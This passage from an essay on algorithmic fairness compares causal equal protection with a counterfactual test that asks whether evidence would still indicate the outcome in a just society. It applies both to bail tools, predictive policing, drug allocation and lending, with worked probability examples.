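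It fails if race also affects the evidence by another route. One such route is a witness's greater readiness to accuse Black people. Segregation can be another, even when the witness bears no malice. Di Bello and colleagues give the example of people whose disadvantages confine them to violent neighbourhoods, where more of them own guns, so the police are more likely to find a matching bullet in an innocent person's home. Di Bello and O'Neil had similarly noticed that residents of high-crime areas are near crime scenes more often, which gives eyewitnesses more chances to pick them out by mistake. Di Bello and O'Neil also cite a meta-analysis in which white witnesses were 56 per cent more likely than Black witnesses to misidentify an innocent Black suspect.

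Both papers propose giving such evidence less weight. If it turns up more often against innocent Black people, its likelihood ratio is lower for them, and a court that reasons correctly should recognize this. Causal equal protection may therefore require a court to consider race explicitly, which is surprising for a principle against racial disparity.

The adjustment does not always remove the violation, although Di Bello and colleagues say that it does. Suppose witnesses identify guilty defendants half the time, innocent residents of a segregated high-crime district 2 per cent of the time, and other innocent defendants 1 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 25 for residents and 50 for others. A jury starting from even odds should put the probability of guilt at about 96 per cent for an identified resident and 98 per cent for any other identified defendant. If it convicts above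 90 per cent, it convicts both, and innocent residents still run twice the risk of conviction. If it convicts only above 97 per cent, it convicts no residents on this evidence, and other innocent defendants run the greater risk. Weighing evidence accurately and spreading the risk of error evenly are separate aims, and a court may have to compromise on one to achieve the other.

### When the score comes before the outcome

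Di Bello and colleagues point out that a decision based only on predictive evidence, such as income, puts the innocent and the guilty at the same risk, in the sense that the decision about a guilty person would have been the same had they been innocent. This also has a consequence, which they do not draw, for any score calculated in advance.

Take an invented tool for bail decisions that relies on whether a defendant has been exposed to violence. Membership of one group raises the chance of exposure, through segregation, from 10 to 30 per cent. The tool flags 20 per cent of exposed people as dangerous and 5 per cent of everyone else, and whether it flags someone depends on nothing else. The two risks in the equation are

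$$0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

$$0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 6.5\%$$

The false positive rates also depend on how many people offend. Suppose that 40 per cent of exposed people and 10 per cent of the rest do. Exposed people then make up a smaller share of non-offenders than of each group as a whole, about 22 per cent in the first group and 7 per cent in the second. The false positive rates are therefore 8.3 and 6.0 per cent. The tool is unequal by both standards, but they measure different things. Learning that someone did not offend is evidence that they were not exposed, whereas preventing someone from offending does not change whether they were exposed.

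The larger figures, 9.5 and 6.5 per cent, are also simply the shares of each group that the tool flags. Fixing the outcome made no difference, because it lies in the future when the tool produces its score. For the same reason, the equations for false positives and false negatives collapse into one:

$$P(C=1 \mid do[A=1]) = P(C=1 \mid do[A=0])$$

For bail, lending and hiring, then, causal equal protection requires equal rates of positive decisions when only the trait is switched and its effects follow. It no longer concerns errors. A tool that correctly predicted every offence in the example would flag 19 per cent of the first group and 13 per cent of the second. It would misclassify no one and so satisfy classification parity, but it would violate this equation. Hedden reports that most researchers reject the purely statistical requirement of equal positive rates largely for this reason.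 The causal version is less demanding, since it permits differences like the one between young Muslims and older Christians, but it has the same problem with a perfect predictor.

One repair is to switch the trait by intervention but only observe the outcome, replacing $do[Y=0]$ with $Y=0$. The perfect tool would then pass, the age-based tool would still pass for religion, and the tool in the example would still fail, at 8.3 against 6.0 per cent. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi suggested this reading in *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), where they called their principle "counterfactual fairness conditional on the target variable". When all the evidence at a trial is diagnostic, the two readings give the same answer, which may be why the difference is easy to miss.

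On the stricter reading, the tool could comply by flagging only 10 per cent of exposed people in the first group, which brings its overall rate down to 6.5 per cent. Two defendants with the same history would then have different chances of detention because of their group. The tool could instead ignore exposure, but it would lose whatever accuracy exposure provides. Di Bello and colleagues suspect that using predictive evidence always means choosing between accuracy and this sort of fairness, though they call their remarks tentative. In 2023 they described the principle as pro tanto, meaning that accuracy and other consequences can outweigh it.

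Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi say that their principle can be generalised beyond criminal justice but do not work out how. With Herlitz and Heidari, Loi developed a separate principle for prediction-based decisions of every kind. Under this principle, people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their socially salient and morally arbitrary traits. Applying it to loans requires settling what those features are. If the relevant feature is whether the applicant will repay, the principle compares people who repay with other people who repay, and does not reduce to requiring equal lending rates.

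### Whether race can be switched

All of this assumes that one can change a person's race in a model and let the effects follow. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that this idea makes sense. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal modeller draws one arrow from sex to admission and another that passes through the choice of department. To isolate the first, the modeller imagines sending every application to the maths department and then switching the sex on the form. Causal equal protection has the same structure, since it holds innocence fixed and then changes race.

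The procedure requires modularity, which means each arrow must stand for a separate mechanism that could be altered without disturbing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race do not meet this condition. On their view, the things modellers draw as effects of sex, such as the subjects women study, are part of what makes someone a woman in a given society. Without them, only bodily features remain, with none of the social meaning that makes sex discrimination wrong. If they are right, race is not a separate thing at the start of the chain that leads to income, so there is no fact about what a defendant's income would have been had only his race been different.

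Di Bello and colleagues have a partial reply. They grant that changing someone's race would probably change much else about them, since race is "embedded in complex ways in the structure of society", and their rule lets income and other consequences change too. This answers the complaint that nobody can change race while keeping the rest of a life constant. It doesn't answer the deeper complaint, because it still treats those other things as consequences. Their own example of the people who care little for careers has this problem. They call the preferences "constitutive" of a racial identity and then speak of a causal path from race to income, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that one thing cannot be both part of race and an effect of it.

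The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another reply, from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, who keeps the causal model by looking at signals of race instead of race itself. We could change a defendant's name or face, at least in a thought experiment, without changing his history. This makes sense of the complaint against the biased jury, which reacts to what it sees. It does not help the defendant whom the income-based algorithm detained, because that algorithm never received a signal of his race.

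## Whether the evidence would hold in a just society

In their October 2025 paper, Loi and colleagues ask whether a piece of evidence would still be probative in a society without a particular structural injustice. A structural injustice is a social process, such as segregation, that systematically deprives large groups of people. This question replaces their earlier one, which was what would happen if a person's race were different.

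Their main example is a pair of algorithms for directing police patrols. One analyses historical crime data and sends extra patrols wherever it predicts crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it scans footage from nearby cameras for suspects and directs officers to the scene or the surrounding area. Both send police to minority neighbourhoods more often, because violent crime is more common there. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that the average rate in Black neighbourhoods is five times that in white ones. Innocent residents there therefore run a greater risk that officers will stop, search or even shoot them.

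Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti nevertheless find the first algorithm less fair than the second. They don't claim that cameras are better overall, since cameras may be worse for privacy. They also don't think error rates explain the difference in fairness. If the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on historical data, so that both systems had the same false positive rate, the first would still seem less fair.

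### Two earlier explanations

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that people have a reason not to compound a past injustice. In her view, you compound an injustice if you take it, or its immediate effects, as your reason for acting and so make the harm worse. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and therefore more likely to die during the year, so the abuse also costs her money.

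Loi and colleagues object that both patrol algorithms compound injustice in this sense, because segregation and underfunded schools contributed to the crime in both the footage and the historical data. But on Hellman's principle, compounding injustice is only one reason against an action, and other reasons can outweigh it. A robbery in progress gives the police a much stronger reason to go somewhere than a forecast does, so she could accept that both algorithms compound injustice and still object only to the one that uses historical data. Her explanation would then depend on the urgency of the response and not on the kind of evidence.

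In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, the philosophers Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Loi and colleagues reply that this standard cannot separate the two algorithms, because both operate in the same unjust society. This reply is too hasty, because Lazar and Stone also hold that poor performance for a disadvantaged group is worse when it results from training on an unjust past, which is a more obvious problem for forecasts than for footage. Still, their standard would not rule out a forecast that was equally accurate for every group but owed all of its accuracy to segregation.

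### The four steps

The counterfactual independence test is meant to detect it. (The authors disclose that the AI model Claude 3.7 helped them formulate the principle at an early stage.) It has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without it and ask whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.
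4. If so, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

For historical crime data, the mechanism might begin with redlining, the practice of denying mortgages and other services to minority neighbourhoods. Redlining led to segregation and disinvestment, which led to underfunded schools, few jobs, concentrated poverty and finally more crime. Without redlining and segregation, the authors argue, crime would probably be spread more evenly and the locations of past crimes would be a poor guide to future ones, so the data fail the test.

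The mechanism is different at a train station, which draws crowds that give thieves anonymity and distracted victims. No step in that chain is unjust, so historical data about thefts at the station pass the test. A forecast that responds to several break-ins on one block over a few nights also passes. Camera footage of a crime passes because the crime causes the recording through the camera's physics, which would be the same in a just society.

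### Three patients and a scarce drug

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi also apply the test to an algorithm that allocates a scarce or costly drug to the patients most likely to benefit. One patient has a genetic variant that makes the drug less effective. This evidence passes the test because the variant would have the same effect in a just society.

Another patient has type 2 diabetes, which also makes the drug less effective. Diabetes is more common in marginalised communities, partly because they have had less access to nutritious food and preventive care. The evidence still passes the test, because although fewer people in those communities would have diabetes in a just society, the drug would work less well in those who had it.

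A third patient has a low income and unstable housing. The drug would work normally in her body, but she may miss appointments or have nowhere to store it. This evidence fails the test because her circumstances would no longer predict a worse result in a society with equal access. The hospital can also address them, for instance by arranging transport or help with housing, but such support would not make the drug work better in the patient with diabetes.

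The diabetes case raises a problem for the policing case. Fewer neighbourhoods would be poor in a just society, but one that became poor for an innocent reason, such as a local mine running out, might still have more crime. If so, poverty is like diabetes, in that injustice explains who has it but not why it leads to the outcome. Evidence of a neighbourhood's poverty would then pass the test. Loi and colleagues could answer that poverty leads to crime only in combination with other injustices, such as bad schools, but this is an empirical claim that they assume in their causal chain and do not establish. The test is easier to apply to physical or biological mechanisms, as with cameras and drugs, than to the social mechanisms that most of the disputed algorithms depend on.

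### Punishment and support

Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Under the second half of the principle, people should be more cautious about using it punitively, for example to send patrols or restrict someone's liberty. Failing the test is an additional reason to use the evidence supportively. If injustice has raised the risk of diabetes in a minority community, this strengthens the case for offering its members a prevention programme. A city could likewise use historical crime data to decide where to improve street lighting or fund community mediation.

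The principle places no extra restriction on evidence that would hold in a just society. A blood alcohol test can justify suspending a driver's licence or offering the driver treatment, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Whether a use is punitive or supportive depends partly on how people carry out the policy. In a footnote, Loi and colleagues allow that police presence can be supportive if officers behave like neighbours who are there to help. An algorithm that only chooses where to send a patrol does not determine whether the patrol is punitive.

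### What the bail tools measure

Loi and colleagues expect two tools for predicting reoffending, COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), to fail. They say the tools use factors such as "prior arrests, address of residence, or employment status".

This description is wrong for the PSA. *How the PSA Works*, the official guide from the US project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, three kinds of prior conviction (misdemeanour, felony and violent), recent and older failures to appear in court, and any prior sentence to incarceration. The list includes pending charges but not past arrests. The Arnold Foundation's fact sheet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, on the California courts' website, states that the tool does not use home address, employment, income or education.

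The description fits COMPAS better. The R Street Institute (2023) lists criminal history, employment and education, and living situation among its categories, but notes that the developer keeps the details secret. Researchers have often said that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, but the developer, equivant, denies this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The federal courts' pretrial tool would have been a clearer example than either, since it considers employment status, education and whether the defendant owns or rents a home, according to the R Street Institute's table.

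The PSA could still fail because of its other factors. Loi and colleagues argue that discriminatory policing and prosecution shape criminal records, so that without racial discrimination the correlation between prior convictions and future crime "could well disappear". This is doubtful. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more convictions, and later more arrests, than equally law-abiding people elsewhere. The PSA predicts new arrests, so some of its accuracy may come from the same policing affecting both. Fair policing would remove that part. But it would also remove convictions that reflect surveillance more than conduct, so a conviction could then be a better sign of actual offending. Hellman makes the related point that aggressive policing makes arrests a worse proxy for crime among Black people than among white people.

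The remaining factors would probably get mixed results. Young people would presumably commit more crime in a just society too, so age should pass. A missed court date resembles the third patient's missed appointments if the defendant had no transport, but not if he fled. In the first case, the principle would favour giving him a lift to court over detaining him. Loi and colleagues sketch a tool that would pass. It relies only on factors such as the severity of the current offence, credible threats made during it and stated plans to flee.

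They also name two patrol forecasting systems, PredPol and HunchLab, as examples that fail. Neither is a good guide to the current market. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and its maker, by then called Geolitica, was due to shut down at the end of 2023, according to a WIRED report reposted in TGN's Newsletter. The digital rights group EFF notes that ShotSpotter, now SoundThinking, had already acquired HunchLab. Patrol software is still spreading. SoundThinking announced that the customer base of its patrol product, ResourceRouter, more than doubled in 2024.

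### A society nobody has observed

An obvious objection is that nobody knows what a just society would be like. Segregation and poverty have affected so much that any claim about a world without them may be guesswork. Loi and colleagues reply that every counterfactual judgment is uncertain, and that reasonable confidence is enough. Witnesses would almost certainly still see and report suspects running from crime scenes. But postcodes would probably not predict creditworthiness without residential segregation, since in the authors' view they predict it now because they reflect racially unequal access to wealth.

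The reply works for the witness but is harder to apply to the postcode. Homes in a just society would presumably still differ in price, so people of similar wealth might live near each other even without racial segregation. A postcode would then still carry some information about who can repay a loan, though perhaps less than today.

The test does not handle such partial cases well. For example, a hypothetical piece of evidence about defendants awaiting trial might have a likelihood ratio of 3 today and 2 in a society without the relevant injustice. If 20 per cent of defendants in both societies would reoffend on release, the evidence would raise a defendant's probability of reoffending to 43 per cent today and 33 per cent in the other society.

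By the authors' definition, evidence must "retain its probative value" in a just society, and this evidence passes because a ratio of 2 is still probative. But they also say that historical crime data fail because the data's value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and by that standard this evidence fails. Nearly all social statistics would fail the stricter test, since injustice affects most of them a little, while evidence whose ratio fell from 3 to 1.1 would pass the more lenient one.

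One could instead count only the part of the evidence's strength that would survive in a just society. A judge who detains defendants above a 40 per cent risk would then treat this defendant as a 33 per cent risk and release him. This gives the principle a definite effect, but the judge would knowingly release people whose actual risk is 43 per cent. Someone would also have to estimate the ratio of 2, which is much harder than being reasonably confident that the link would weaken. Hellman allows for degrees in a less demanding way. She thinks people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason against an action is weaker when the action is less likely to compound an injustice.

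### Refusing a loan

The 2025 paper mentions credit only in the postcode example and does not say what a lender should do. To apply the principle to lending, we have to decide whether refusing a loan is punitive. The authors describe punitive uses as imposing burdens or sanctions, and supportive uses as allocating resources or delivering care. A bank that refuses a loan withholds a resource, which is not obviously a sanction.

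Two things suggest that Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi would call rejecting a loan application punitive. They treat denying the drug to the third patient as a punitive response, although the hospital, like the lender, only withholds something. And Di Bello and Gong, in *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, group loan rejection with preventive detention as a "punitive or coercive decision".

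The hospital can make the drug work as well for the third patient as for anyone else by arranging transport, but a bank can't easily raise an applicant's income. If the bank lends anyway, it has to absorb the expected losses or pass them on to other borrowers, and an applicant who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused.

Hellman considers this problem more fully. In one of her cases, employers discriminate against Darnell, so he earns less. A lender tries to avoid relying on income by using machine learning to find other predictors, such as credit history, health and marital status, but the same discrimination may have affected all of these. Hellman thinks the lender has a reason not to reject him on such grounds, though it may be decisive only for applicants who fall slightly short of the lender's standard. In Amy's insurance case, she considers the reason strong enough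 to rule out the higher price. A single insurer that acted on this reason could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so she suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

Hellman's principle also constrains decisions in cases where the test does not. She describes Aliyah, who lacks the skills an employer wants because the state underfunded her school. If those skills would matter for the job in a just society, evidence that Aliyah lacks them passes the test, so the test adds no constraint on the employer. Hellman would still have the employer count the injustice as a reason in Aliyah's favour.

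### Evidence and control

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen had already reached similar conclusions about postcodes and income in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), without imagining another society. She argues that people have a right to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of the law. The state may therefore use a predictor against people only if they can deliberately control it and can know that the state uses it. Any extra burdens they cannot avoid must bring greater benefits to the same people. Jorgensen excludes postcode, income, education and previous contact with the police as grounds for extra scrutiny or punishment, because using them would further burden people whom society has already treated unjustly.

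Jorgensen also excludes age, which nobody can control, although age would probably pass the counterfactual test. The two approaches differ most over an example that Loi and colleagues use for another purpose. In it, one tool predicts reoffending from income and postcode, while another uses cortisol levels and heart rate variability as signs of an impulsive temperament. Loi and colleagues expect many people to find the second tool less troubling. Jorgensen's requirement of control rules out both. She has a point, because a defendant detained for his cortisol levels could complain that nothing he did would have made a difference. Loi and colleagues can accept this, since they say only that evidence which passes their test is permissible "absent other moral constraints".

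Jorgensen also raises a problem for their distinction between punishment and support. Suppose a court never uses high scores against anyone and only waives bail for people with low scores. This looks supportive, but it mainly benefits people without the marks of disadvantage. Jorgensen fears that this could entrench inequality, and that the majority would lose interest in the people still in jail. Where the 2025 paper treats failing the test as a reason for support, its examples help people whom injustice has disadvantaged. The principle should explicitly require that support go to such people, or it would seem to recommend the bail waiver.

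### Two principles from the same authors

Loi and colleagues argue that causal accounts of fairness cannot separate the two patrol algorithms, because race influences the output of both. That may be true of the accounts they cite, but their own account, causal equal protection, can separate them. In 2024, Di Bello and colleagues exempted any influence of race that passes through the outcome itself. If the outcome is whether a crime is happening in a given area, the camera system qualifies for this exemption, because when there is no crime, the cameras record none, whoever lives there. The forecasting algorithm does not qualify, because it relies on past crime and would still send patrols. Causal equal protection therefore gives the verdict they want without requiring anyone to imagine a just society.

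But it does so only for areas. If the outcome is whether a particular resident is guilty, the camera system fails as well. Even if she is innocent, her neighbours' crimes still bring police to her street, and segregation may be why she lives there. The counterfactual test avoids this complication because it depends on why the evidence indicates crime, not on who bears the risk of error.

For the same reason, the two principles can conflict. In the 2024 example of people who earn less because their culture places little value on a career, causal equal protection rules out an algorithm that treats low income as a sign of danger. The counterfactual test would allow it, provided that injustice plays no part in linking low income to crime. The principles also conflict in the case of the patient with diabetes. If causal equal protection were extended to medicine, it would count against using diabetes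 as evidence, because belonging to a marginalised group makes a person more likely to have diabetes, and so to go without the drug. The counterfactual test allows the evidence because diabetes would make the drug less effective in any society.

An algorithm can also satisfy causal equal protection while relying on evidence that fails the counterfactual test. Suppose discrimination explains both why members of a minority earn less and why low income predicts crime. An algorithm could use income but apply a more lenient threshold to the minority, so that being a member does not raise an innocent person's risk of detention. That would satisfy causal equal protection, which permits the direct use of race to even out risks. But the evidence would still fail the counterfactual test. If a court detained an innocent person for being poor, he could still object that his poverty counted against him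 only because of an injustice.
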